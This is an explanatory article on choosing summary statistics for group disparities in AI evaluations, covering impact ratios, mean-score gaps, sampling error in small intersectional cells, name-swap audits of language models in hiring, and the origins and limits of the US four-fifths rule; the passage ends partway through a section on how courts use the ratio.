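# Choosing summary statistics for group disparities in AI evaluations when subgroups are small

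## What is being summarised when an AI system is compared across groups?

A disaggregated evaluation measures an AI system's performance separately for each group of people. Researchers and auditors run such evaluations to find group disparities, meaning differences in how the system treats or serves the groups. In the well-known early Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. Evaluators now make similar comparisons for hiring tools, hospital software and chatbots. Developers publish some of these results when they release a model, but Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) that outside researchers report them in much more detail.

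Every evaluation that compares an AI system across groups reduces many individual results to a few numbers, such as a pass rate for each group, an average score, a ratio between two groups, or the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Two of these numbers can support opposite conclusions about the same data. All of them become unreliable when groups are small, and groups shrink quickly when an evaluator combines characteristics, for example by looking at older women from one ethnic minority.

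### A résumé-scoring tool

Suppose a company uses a tool to score 2,000 job applicants' résumés from 0 to 100. A score is the number that an AI system, or a grader of that system, gives to one person, item or answer. The company interviews everyone who scores 60 or more, so 60 is its threshold, or cut score. The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who pass the threshold. If 400 of the 1,000 men and 340 of the 1,000 women pass, the selection rates are 40% for men and 34% for women.

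The company also knows which of five ethnic categories and which of four age bands each applicant belongs to. Each group with a result of its own is a subgroup, and a subgroup that combines two or more attributes is an intersectional cell. Two sexes, five categories and four age bands make 40 cells, with 50 people in each on average. By ethnic category alone, the results are these:

| Category | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
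|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 320 | 40% | 1.00 |
| B | 500 | 190 | 38% | 0.95 |
| C | 350 | 119 | 34% | 0.85 |
| D | 250 | 80 | 32% | 0.80 |
| E | 100 | 31 | 31% | 0.775 |

The impact ratio in the last column is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Category E's ratio is below 0.8, but it would have been above it if two more of its applicants had been selected.

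### From individual scores to one figure

Turning 2,000 scores into a statement about disparity requires deciding how to summarise one group, how to compare two groups, and how to condense many groups into one figure. Often a software package or a regulation fixes these choices, and they go unnoticed.

A single group's scores can be summarised by a selection rate, a mean or a median. The selection rate uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on, so an applicant with 59 counts the same as one with 12. The mean uses the whole score; in the example men average 56.2 and women 53.8. The median is the score of the person in the middle. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. For tools that score people, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a "scoring rate", the share of a category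 that scores above the median of the whole sample. That median acts as a threshold that about half of all applicants pass, whatever cut-off the employer applies. If the invented scores follow a bell curve, women's scoring rate is 0.88 of men's, while their selection rate at the company's threshold is 0.85 of men's.

Calculating an error rate also requires knowing each person's true outcome. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) examine the selection rate and false negative rate of a model that refers diabetes patients to extra care after they leave hospital. The false negative rate here is the share of patients readmitted within 30 days whom the model had scored below the threshold. A hospital can find out which patients were readmitted, but an employer seldom learns how well a rejected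 applicant would have done, which is one reason hiring audits rely so heavily on selection rates.

The selection rates for men and women differ by 6 percentage points, and their ratio, the impact ratio, is 0.85. The odds of passing, which are passes divided by failures, are 400/600 = 0.67 for men and 340/660 = 0.52 for women, so the odds ratio is 0.77. Applying the 0.8 threshold to the odds ratio by mistake would flag this gap, even though the impact ratio is above the threshold. The standardised difference (*d*) is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation, the typical distance of an individual score from the mean. Here the gap is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 15, so *d* is 0.16.

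There is no agreement on which of these measures is best. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends differences over ratios because the impact ratio and the odds ratio react strongly to imbalances in group size and in the share of positive outcomes. Murphy and Jacobs, in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, want discrimination litigation to put more weight on measures such as *d*. A ratio also depends on whether it compares pass rates or rejection rates. Women pass at 0.85 times the men's rate, but the company rejects them at 1.10 times the men's rate, and the two ratios need not move together. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, gives the example of a test that 20% of one group and 37% of another fail. Lowering the cut-off, with no change in anyone's ability, reduces the failure rates to 5%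 and about 13%. The ratio of failure rates then rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09.

Unlike the ratio, the difference translates directly into a number of people. A difference of 6 points means that if the women had been interviewed at the men's rate, 60 more of the 1,000 would have had an interview. The ratio shows how much worse one person's chances are relative to another's. Both are worth knowing, and statistics alone cannot determine which matters more.

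With five categories, or 40 cells, there are too many pairs to read one by one, and evaluators turn to a cross-group summary, one number that condenses the results of many subgroups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call this a "meta-metric", to keep it apart from the "base metric" for each group, and they list six. Applied to the table above:

- the gap between best and worst is 9 points;
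- the ratio of best to worst is 1.29, which is the impact ratio of category E turned upside down;
- the largest distance from the average of the five rates, 35%, is 5 points;
- the average distance from that 35% is 3.2 points;
- the variance, the sum of squared distances divided by one less than the number of groups, is 15, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

The last, the generalised entropy index, comes from the study of economic inequality and uses each group's rate as a proportion of the average. These summaries respond to different changes. If category C's rate rose from 34% to 37%, the variance would change but the gap between best and worst would stay at 9 points. In this form, all of them give the 100 people in category E the same total weight as the 800 in category A, which is why the average here is 35% although 37% of all applicants passed. New York does not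 use such a summary. Auditors there calculate impact ratios for each category of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of the two combined, and the employer or employment agency must publish them on its website.

### Sampling error, and four numbers that describe it

The tool scored all 2,000 applicants, and among them women's pass rate was exactly 6 points lower than men's. But the company wants to know how the tool affects women in general, including next year's applicants, and for that question these 1,000 women are one of many possible samples. Sampling error is the difference between a group's measured result and its true value that arises because only some cases were tested. Similarly, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as a random draw from an unseen, unlimited set of similar questions.

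The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a pass rate *p* among *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the women, this is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, and for the men it is also about 1.5 points. The standard error of the gap between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 2.2 points for this 6-point gap.

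A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which here is 1.8 to 10.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with a gap too small to matter and with one much larger than 6 points. The 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true gap over many repetitions, provided all its assumptions hold. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true gap. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) reject that reading in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, because a given interval either contains the true value or does not.

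The p-value of the gap is about 0.005. If men and women had the same true selection rate and the test's other assumptions held, a gap of 6 points or more in either direction would occur about five times in a thousand. The p-value is not the probability that the tool treats men and women alike, though people often confuse the two. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 researchers, students and professionals and found such errors in every kind of group, including statistics teachers. Showing people intervals instead of p-values removed some of the mistakes, but many remained.

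Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 34%, and the company calls a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the power is about 79%, so the company would miss the 6-point gap about one time in five.

In two cells of 50 people where 20 and 17 pass, the rates are again 40% and 34%, but the standard error of the gap is now 9.6 points, the interval runs from −13 to +25, the p-value is 0.53 and the power is about 10%. An analyst who concluded that the sexes differ overall but not within this category and age band would be misreading the numbers, because the gap is identical. Greenland and colleagues give the same warning using two trials whose results agree perfectly, both finding a difference of exactly 3. The p-value is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error of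 2 and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1.

### Cells that run out of people, and cells that a tester can fill

The 2,000 applicants average 1,000 per sex, 200 per combination of sex and ethnic category, and 50 once age is added. Adding three levels of education would reduce the average to 17, and adding a yes-or-no question about disability would reduce it to 8. Real groups are uneven, so some cells are smaller than the average. Category E has 100 applicants. If half are women and 16% of those women are 60 or over, the cell of older women in category E has 8 people, and each of them changes its selection rate by 12.5 percentage points.

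Small subgroups also occur in real data. Of the 5,000 patients in the evaluation data of Herlihy and colleagues, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. A quarter of their 32 cells hold fewer than ten patients. In the Adult income data, a standard test bed for fairness research, Lum and colleagues found many combinations of race and ten-year age band that contained only one person. The New York department's worked example for scoring tools has two cells of 4 applicants each, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and women. Three of the men and two of the women score above the median, and this difference of one person gives impact ratios of 1.00 for the men and 0.67 for the women.

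Cells like these are small because few such people applied, and the only way to enlarge them is to wait for more applicants or pool data from elsewhere. In a name-swap audit, the tester instead puts different names on the same résumé and compares what the system does with each version, so the cells can be as large as the tester chooses. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses eight combinations of race and gender with 40 first names in each. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 language models decide on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a distinctively Black or distinctively white name. That was enough to establish gaps of less than one percentage point, such as 0.70 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The invented company would need roughly 77,000 real men and 77,000 real women to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size between them.

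Part of this precision comes from the pairing. Both profiles in a pair have the same education and work history, so differences between résumés cancel out, and only pairs in which the two names get different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. The white name got the better answer in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

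Generated versions of the same case are not independent evidence, though. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, for a total of 29,808. A model's answers to twelve versions of one résumé resemble each other, so they used the candidate, not the version, as the unit of analysis. Ignoring this kind of dependence can greatly understate uncertainty. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

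A generated cell may also fail to represent the group on its label, even if it has 2,484 members. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that a résumé was meant to suggest, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, the Native American ones 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. And a name swap measures how a system reacts to a name, not how it treats real applicants, whose résumés do differ. New York's rules require an audit to use historical data from real use of the tool, and allow an employer to use test data only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit.

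### Cause and justice

Passing every statistical check doesn't show what caused a gap. Women in the example may score lower because the tool penalises something about women's résumés, because the company advertised in places that drew less experienced women, or because the tool favours unbroken employment and so gives lower scores to people who took time off for children. Any of these could produce the same 6-point gap.

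Matched résumés rule out some of these explanations but not all. Keita and colleagues found that the models suggested salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version of a résumé than for the female one, depending on the model and the role the researchers gave it. The two versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, such as "decisive" against "empathetic". A further experiment on 300 résumés crossed names with wording to separate their effects. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording for the rest. The researchers describe their main result as sensitivity to a bundle of cues and decline to call it proof of discrimination in hiring.

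Whether a gap is unjust is a separate question. In *Adverse Impact Analysis*, a volume on employment statistics, adverse impact is the statistical result and disparate impact is the legal framework for judging whether that result breaks the law. Under the US guidelines on hiring tests, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that its scores predict performance at work. A large gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. A small gap may count if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying, and the people it discouraged are not among the 2,000.

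## Why can pass rates and mean scores disagree about the same data?

In the résumé example, men's pass rate is 6 percentage points higher than women's and their mean score is 2.4 points higher. Both gaps come from the same 2,000 scores and are in the same direction, but the two measures can disagree. Two groups can have the same mean score even if one passes half as often as the other, and one gap can close over time while the other widens. This can happen because the mean score is the sum of the pass rates at every threshold the company could have chosen, while the reported pass rate uses only the threshold it did choose.

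### From pass rates to means

Suppose that scores are whole numbers. An applicant who scores 56 would pass if the threshold were 1, or 2, or any number up to 56, and would fail at every threshold from 57 to 100. The score is therefore a count of the thresholds at which the applicant passes. For a whole group, the mean score is the share that passes at threshold 1, plus the share that passes at threshold 2, and so on up to 100. If scores can take any value between 0 and 100, the sum becomes an integral, where *p*(*t*) is the group's pass rate at threshold *t*:

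mean = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ *p*(*t*) d*t*

Subtracting the women's mean from the men's gives the gap:

men's mean − women's mean = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ [*p*(men, *t*) − *p*(women, *t*)] d*t*

The gap between two means is therefore the sum of the pass-rate gaps over all thresholds. The men's lead of 2.4 points on a 100-point scale equals an average pass-rate gap of 2.4 percentage points. If the invented scores follow bell curves, the pass-rate gap varies a lot with the threshold. It is 0.4 percentage points at a threshold of 20, peaks at 6.4 at 55, is 6 at the company's threshold of 60, and falls to 0.4 at 90.

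Men are ahead at all these thresholds, so all the terms in the sum have the same sign. If each group is ahead at some thresholds, positive and negative terms cancel, and the mean gap can be zero even when the pass rates differ at almost every threshold. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) prove a version of the identity that avoids this cancellation by using absolute gaps. The average absolute pass-rate gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They also point out that equal pass rates at one threshold do not imply equal pass rates at another.

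### Two groups with the same mean

Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50, but the standard deviation is 8 in the narrow group and 12 in the wide group. Something like this could happen if a company trained a tool on few résumés from the narrow group, and the tool therefore scored most of that group's résumés near the middle.

The ratio of the two means is 1. Half of each group scores above the overall median of 50, so the ratio of the above-median rates is also 1. New York City first proposed a ratio of average scores for its audits and then replaced it with the above-median rate, but neither version would find any disparity here. The pass rates at other thresholds look quite different:

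| Threshold | Narrow group passes | Wide group passes | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89.4% | 79.8% | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 10.6% | 20.2% | 0.52 | 0.89 |

Each ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one. At a threshold of 60, the narrow group gets interviews about half as often as the wide group, a gap of almost 10 percentage points. At 40, the wide group is behind by the same margin. Across all thresholds, the gaps add up to 1.6 points in the wide group's favour above 50 and 1.6 points in the narrow group's favour below 50, so they cancel and the two mean scores are equal.

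According to *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), most earlier work measured disparity by the difference or ratio of mean scores, which would miss cases where a system treats two groups differently but their means are equal. Researchers use mean scores partly for convenience. Jiang and colleagues note that developers find it hard to train a model under a constraint on its pass rates, and sometimes require equal mean scores instead.

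### Passes or failures

The last two columns of the table contain the same numbers in reverse order. At a threshold of 40, the disparity looks mild if we compare pass rates and severe if we compare failure rates. The impact ratio is 0.89, well above four-fifths, but 20.2% of the wide group fail compared with 10.6% of the narrow group, so the wide group fails almost twice as often.

Whether a policy seems to have reduced a disparity can depend on which outcome is compared. Schield's *Statistical Literacy* describes an attempt by the public schools of St. Paul, Minnesota, to reduce racial disparities in suspensions. Teachers took training in racial equity, the district narrowed the list of behaviour that led to suspension, and principals were told to keep pupils in class when they could. Suspension rates fell by more than a third for both Black and white pupils, but the ratio of the Black rate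 to the white rate rose from 6.2 to 7.6. The ratio of the rates at which pupils avoided suspension must have moved closer to 1, because both rates were now nearer to 100%.

The US National Center for Health Statistics dealt with this problem by choosing one of the two ratios and using it consistently. Scanlan objects that the same forces make both favourable and unfavourable outcomes differ between groups. Those forces cannot have grown stronger and weaker at once, so choosing one ratio does not show what happened to them. His objection is sound if the purpose is to learn whether the underlying difference between two groups has changed. It is weaker if the purpose is to learn how many times more often one group suffers a particular harm, because a ratio of harm rates measures that directly.

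### Selective and unselective thresholds

Because a ratio reacts to how common the outcome is, it also reacts to how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two invented hiring processes. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. The other hires 90% and 73%. The first falls below the four-fifths line and the second does not:

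| | Selective process | Unselective process |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, white and Black | 2% and 1.5% | 90% and 73% |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Difference in pass rates | 0.5 points | 17 points |
| Black rejection rate divided by white | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Implied distance between the means | 0.12 standard deviations | 0.67 standard deviations |

For every 1,000 Black applicants, the selective process hires 5 fewer than it would at the white rate, and the unselective process hires 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim say it is hard to tell which process is worse without knowing more about the job, but that it is not at all obvious that the selective one is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

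*Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories* (Ho and Reardon, 2012) describes the conversion used in the last row of the table. Assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. Each group's pass rate then determines how many standard deviations the threshold lies from its mean. A pass rate of 2% puts the threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the mean and a pass rate of 1.5% puts it 2.17 above, so the two means are 0.12 standard deviations apart. The same calculation for pass rates of 90% and 73% gives a gap of 0.67. Under this assumption, the process that satisfies the four-fifths rule has an underlying gap more than five times as large as the one that breaks it.

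An employer can also change its own impact ratio by moving the pass threshold, without changing any score. If the résumé company raised its threshold from 60 to 70, then 17.9% of men and 14.0% of women would pass. The impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.78, below the four-fifths line, while the difference in pass rates would shrink from 6 to 3.9 percentage points. Lowering the threshold to 30 would give a ratio of 0.98.

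### What the scale of the scores does to a mean

Comparing group means does not require a threshold, but the result can depend on the scale. Suppose one group averages 40 and another 50, a ratio of 0.8. If the developer adds 50 points to everyone's score, the averages become 90 and 100 and the ratio rises to 0.9, even though the applicants' positions relative to one another have not changed. A ratio of means is informative only if zero means none of the quantity being measured, as it does for money or waiting time. A résumé score of zero does not mean no ability, so the ratio of two mean résumé scores partly reflects the developer's arbitrary choice of zero point.

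The difference between the means is still 10 points after that change. Doubling every score would double the difference, but dividing by the standard deviation corrects for that. Neither taking the difference nor dividing by the standard deviation helps if the developer stretches some parts of the scale more than others. For example, two applicants who score 16 and 100 have a mean of 58, and two others who score 49 and 64 have a mean of 56.5. Replacing each score with ten times its square root keeps all four people in the same order, on a scale that still runs from 0 to 100. The first group now has scores of 40 and 100 and a mean of 70, while the second has scores of 70 and 80 and a higher mean of 75.

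A pass rate does not change under any of these operations if the threshold moves with the scores. One person in each group scores at least 60 on the original scale and at least 77.5, the equivalent threshold, on the new one. The pass rate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold, and the mean depends on an arbitrary choice of how the scale is spaced, so switching between them does not avoid an arbitrary choice.

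How much the spacing matters depends on how differently a reasonable developer could have spaced the scale. Ho and Reardon write that it is difficult to defend the claim that a point is worth the same everywhere on an educational test's scale. Few developers of AI scoring tools have a better argument for the spacing of their own scales. Ho and Reardon cite earlier work by Ho in which plausible rescalings moved the standardised difference *d* by more than 0.10. That is small compared with the gaps of half a standard deviation or more that education researchers often study, but the gap between men and women in the résumé example is only 0.16.

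### Lessons from school testing

Education researchers worked through this problem two decades ago, with far more data than most AI evaluators have. The No Child Left Behind Act, which governed US school accountability at the time, made states set a threshold for "proficiency", report the share of each subgroup that reached it, and impose sanctions on schools whose shares were too low. States often published little besides these shares. Ho and Reardon cite a 2007 report which found that the means and standard deviations needed to compare Black and white pupils were available in only 24 states for reading and 25 for mathematics, in many cases only after a formal request.

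Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, plotted a curve for each group showing the share of pupils at or below each score. The vertical distance between the curves at a given score is the gap in pass rates at that threshold. The horizontal distance at a given height is the gap between the groups' scores at that percentile, such as the gap between their median scores. Holland showed that when both curves shift a little to the right, as they often do when schools improve, the vertical and horizontal gaps can easily change in opposite directions.

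In an invented example, two groups of pupils have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 15 and means of 60 and 45. A year later, the higher group's mean has risen by 4 points and the lower group's by 6, so the gap between the means has narrowed from 15 points to 13. If the passing threshold is 45, the higher group's pass rate rises from 84% to 90% and the lower group's from 50% to 66%, so the gap narrows from 34 percentage points to 24. If the threshold is 75, the higher group's pass rate rises from 16% to 23% and the lower group's from 2% to 5%, so the gap widens from 14 percentage points to 18. This happens because a larger share of the higher group starts just below 75, so its pass rate rises more even though its mean rises less.

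In *The problem with “proficiency”*, Ho (2008) made the same argument against the law's reliance on proficiency rates. His work and Holland's show that the trend in a gap can change in size and even in direction when a state picks a different threshold. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the pass-rate gap is largest when the threshold is midway between their means, and it shrinks towards zero as the threshold moves away in either direction. A state that starts with a threshold near the midpoint will therefore report a closing gap when everyone improves, even if the lower group has not caught up.

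Something close to this happened in New York. Eduwonkette (2008), in *When Measuring Achievement Gaps, Beware the Proficiency Trap*, an opinion piece by a pseudonymous blogger, compared seventh-grade mathematics results in the Bronx with those in Westchester, an affluent suburban county:

| | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient in Westchester | 73% | 83% |
| Proficient in the Bronx | 43% | 58% |
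| Gap in proficiency | 30 points | 25 points |
| Gap in mean score | 28 points | 30 points |

By mean score, New York City slipped slightly relative to the suburbs between 2007 and 2008, although its mayor said it was catching up. The average Bronx pupil fell from the 23rd percentile of the Westchester distribution to the 21st. Much of the apparent progress would have appeared without any catching up. If both distributions were bell curves of equal width and had stayed as far apart as in 2007, a rise in Westchester's pass rate to 83% would have gone with a rise to about 57% in the Bronx, a gap of about 26 points.

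This is one grade in one year, and Eduwonkette gives no margin of error for the 2-point change in the mean gap. Shanker Institute's *Proficiency Rates And Achievement Gaps* looked at every state, using fourth-grade mathematics results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils. Between 2009 and 2011, the score gap and the proficiency gap between poorer and better-off pupils gave conflicting trends in one state out of four, and in five states they moved in opposite directions. Scores and rates conflicted much less often within a single group, in seven states for the poorer pupils and two for the better-off pupils. The article acknowledges that some of the changes may have been too small to distinguish from chance, so the results are better evidence that the two statistics often give different answers than that either is wrong in a given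 state.

*The Dependence of Growth-Model Results on Proficiency Cut Scores* (Ho, Lewis and Farris, 2009) studied a later version of the policy, which let states give schools credit for pupils who were not yet proficient but were on course to be. Using other plausible thresholds changed the share of pupils "on track" by more than 20 percentage points. It also reversed the decision on whether a school had met its target in more than 40% of cases.

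### Moving the threshold in face recognition

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, April 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about error rates in AI evaluation. Alsayed tested FaceNet, a face-recognition model, on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. The model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system declares that two photographs show the same person if the similarity of their lists reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. For each type of error, Alsayed subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest group's rate.

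As the threshold rose, the false-positive disparity fell towards 0 and the false-negative disparity rose towards 1. The fall is nearly automatic, because a strict threshold leaves few false positives in any group, and rates that are all close to zero cannot differ by much. But false negatives become common, which leaves room for large differences between groups. An auditor who looked only at false positives would conclude that a stricter threshold had made the system fairer.

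The experiment provides no evidence about demographic bias, since the photographs carry no demographic labels. To study how the measures behave, Alsayed instead grouped people by the first letter of their names, into A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z. His figures need caution. A false-negative disparity near 1 means the system rejected almost all genuine matches in one group and almost none in another, which is surprising for groups formed by initials. He reports no confidence intervals, and in one table he even describes the same disparity as low and fairly stable.

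Alsayed's main contribution, a "Fairness Disagreement Index", is less convincing. It averages how differently the measures score and rank the groups, and it came out between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet and between 0.99 and 1.05 for a second model, ArcFace. He reads values above 1 as substantial disagreement. But his formula ranks groups by accuracy, where high is good, and by error rates, where high is bad, without reversing either. In his table of results by group, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all put the four groups in the same order from best to worst, yet applying the formula to that table still gives about 0.9. The index may therefore mostly reflect whether high values of each measure are good or bad, though the effect of the threshold doesn't depend on the index.

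### The case for each statistic

The best argument for pass rates is that they describe what happens to people. If a company interviews everyone who scores 60 or more, differences below 60 affect the mean but not who gets an interview. A tool could close the gap in means by raising the lowest-scoring women from 10 to 30, without getting any of them an interview. Raghavan and Kim accept a threshold as a reasonable approximation where the employer applies one. The pass rate must use that threshold, not one that the auditor or vendor finds convenient.

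Because means use every score, they make a gap of a given size easier to detect in a small group. They also change little when scores near the threshold rise slightly. In the résumé example, 60 of the 1,000 women score between 57.6 and 60. If a developer raised just those women's scores to 60, the selection rates would be equal, but no score would rise by more than 2.4 points and the mean gap would only shrink from 2.4 points to 2.3. Ho and colleagues mention evidence that schools responded similarly to No Child Left Behind, by concentrating their resources on pupils just below proficiency. Raghavan and Kim warn that an employer could more simply choose a threshold that makes the selection rates look equal while the ranking behind them strongly favours one group.

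Eduwonkette argues for using the full scale because jobs and university places mostly go to people near the top of a pool, so passing a fixed threshold is not enough. This is a good reason to distrust a proficiency rate, but it doesn't fully justify using the mean. Raghavan and Kim note that some employers rank applicants and interview down the list until someone takes the job. If such an employer ranked equal numbers of applicants from the narrow and wide groups, nearly nine in ten of those scoring above 70 would come from the wide group, although the two groups have the same mean.

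## Where did the four-fifths rule come from, and what is it for?

Evaluators who compare groups' pass rates usually judge the ratio against 0.8. This threshold comes from US employment law of the 1970s, where it helped officials decide which employers' hiring tests to examine. Computer scientists later adopted it as a standard of fairness, a more demanding use that the officials never intended.

### From California to the federal government

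Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination but left unclear whether employers could keep using tests that white applicants passed more often than Black applicants. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black candidates at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that a practice could break the law through its effects alone. The Justice Department now reads that ruling much more narrowly, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

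If a test can be unlawful because of its effects, someone has to decide how large an effect is worth pursuing. In 1971, California's anti-discrimination agency, the Fair Employment Practice Commission, convened a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, made up of 32 professionals. According to Thomas's *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, the committee drew up the 80% test, and the state's October 1972 guidelines were the first government document to apply it to disparate impact.

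Thomas gives no reason for choosing 80%. The usual explanation comes from Dan Biddle's book on adverse impact, which says that some people involved wanted 70% and others 90%, so the committee settled on the midpoint. It adds that the committee wanted a test that field investigators could calculate by hand. This account is plausible, but it was published some thirty years after the meetings, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is right, 80% was a compromise between officials and experts, and nobody derived it from data on how tests perform or employers behave.

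Several federal agencies shared the job of enforcing Title VII, and each had its own guidelines on testing. To settle on a single position, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), which made the four-fifths ratio part of federal policy.

### A trigger for validation

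The rule is one sentence in section 4D of the Guidelines. The agencies will "generally" regard a race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate as "evidence of adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally will not if it is more than four-fifths.

An employer had to validate a selection procedure only if it had adverse impact. The employer could do so by showing that scores predict performance at work, that the test's content represents the work itself, or that the test measures a trait the job depends on. The ratio therefore helped agencies decide which procedures to examine and helped employers judge when they needed a validity study.

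The agencies intended the four-fifths rule only as a first check. Raghavan and Kim note that the agencies called it a "rule of thumb" and a "practical device" for finding serious discrepancies, and disclaimed its use for resolving individual complaints. In official questions and answers published in the Federal Register (1979), the agencies said the rule did not mean they would tolerate up to 20% discrimination, because the ratio served only to draw a first inference and to justify asking for more information.

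Section 4D also allows departures from the ratio in both directions. Smaller differences may still count as adverse impact if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer disproportionately discouraged people in a group from applying. Larger ones may not count if they rest on "small numbers" and are not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made a group's applicants atypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

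These provisos change the outcome in the résumé example:

| Comparison | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 0.85 | No | 0.005 |
| Category D with category A | 0.80 | No | 0.02 |
| Category E with category A | 0.775 | Yes | 0.07 |

Category E is the only one with a ratio below four-fifths, but it is also the only one of the three comparisons that is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level when each is tested separately, because it has just 100 applicants. An official who read the whole of section 4D could reasonably leave E alone and pursue the gap between men and women. Category D's ratio is exactly four-fifths, and the rule's wording covers only ratios below and above that value. Thomas treats exactly 80% as a pass.

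The Guidelines also cover fewer groups than the 40 cells of the example. They do not apply to age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute, so they do not cover the four age bands. The agencies did not require employers to compare combinations of sex and race. In the 1979 questions and answers, they reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on either sex or on any racial group was unlikely to have one on a subgroup such as Black women, although the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

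That reasoning may hold for many tests, but it is not mathematically guaranteed to. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 in each combination of two sexes and two ethnic groups. Men of the first group and women of the second pass at 60%, and everyone else passes at 40%. Each sex and each ethnic group then has a selection rate of 50%, so the impact ratios for sex and ethnicity are both 1.00, but the ratio between the lowest and highest pass rates among the four combinations is 0.67.

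A third limit is that the agencies look first at the whole selection process. Under section 4C, the "bottom line" provision, they will not usually examine the separate stages if the overall process shows no adverse impact. A company could therefore offset a low ratio from a résumé-scoring tool with later interviews that favour the group the tool had screened out, but this would not help the applicants the tool rejected. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not defeat a claim by people whom one stage excluded, so an employer could still lose in court even if the agencies did not examine that stage.

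### What judges do with the ratio

Most of the law on disparate impact grew out of lawsuits by private plaintiffs and civil rights groups, and the Guidelines do not bind judges. A case has three steps. The plaintiff must first show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. This is the only step where a selection ratio can matter. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

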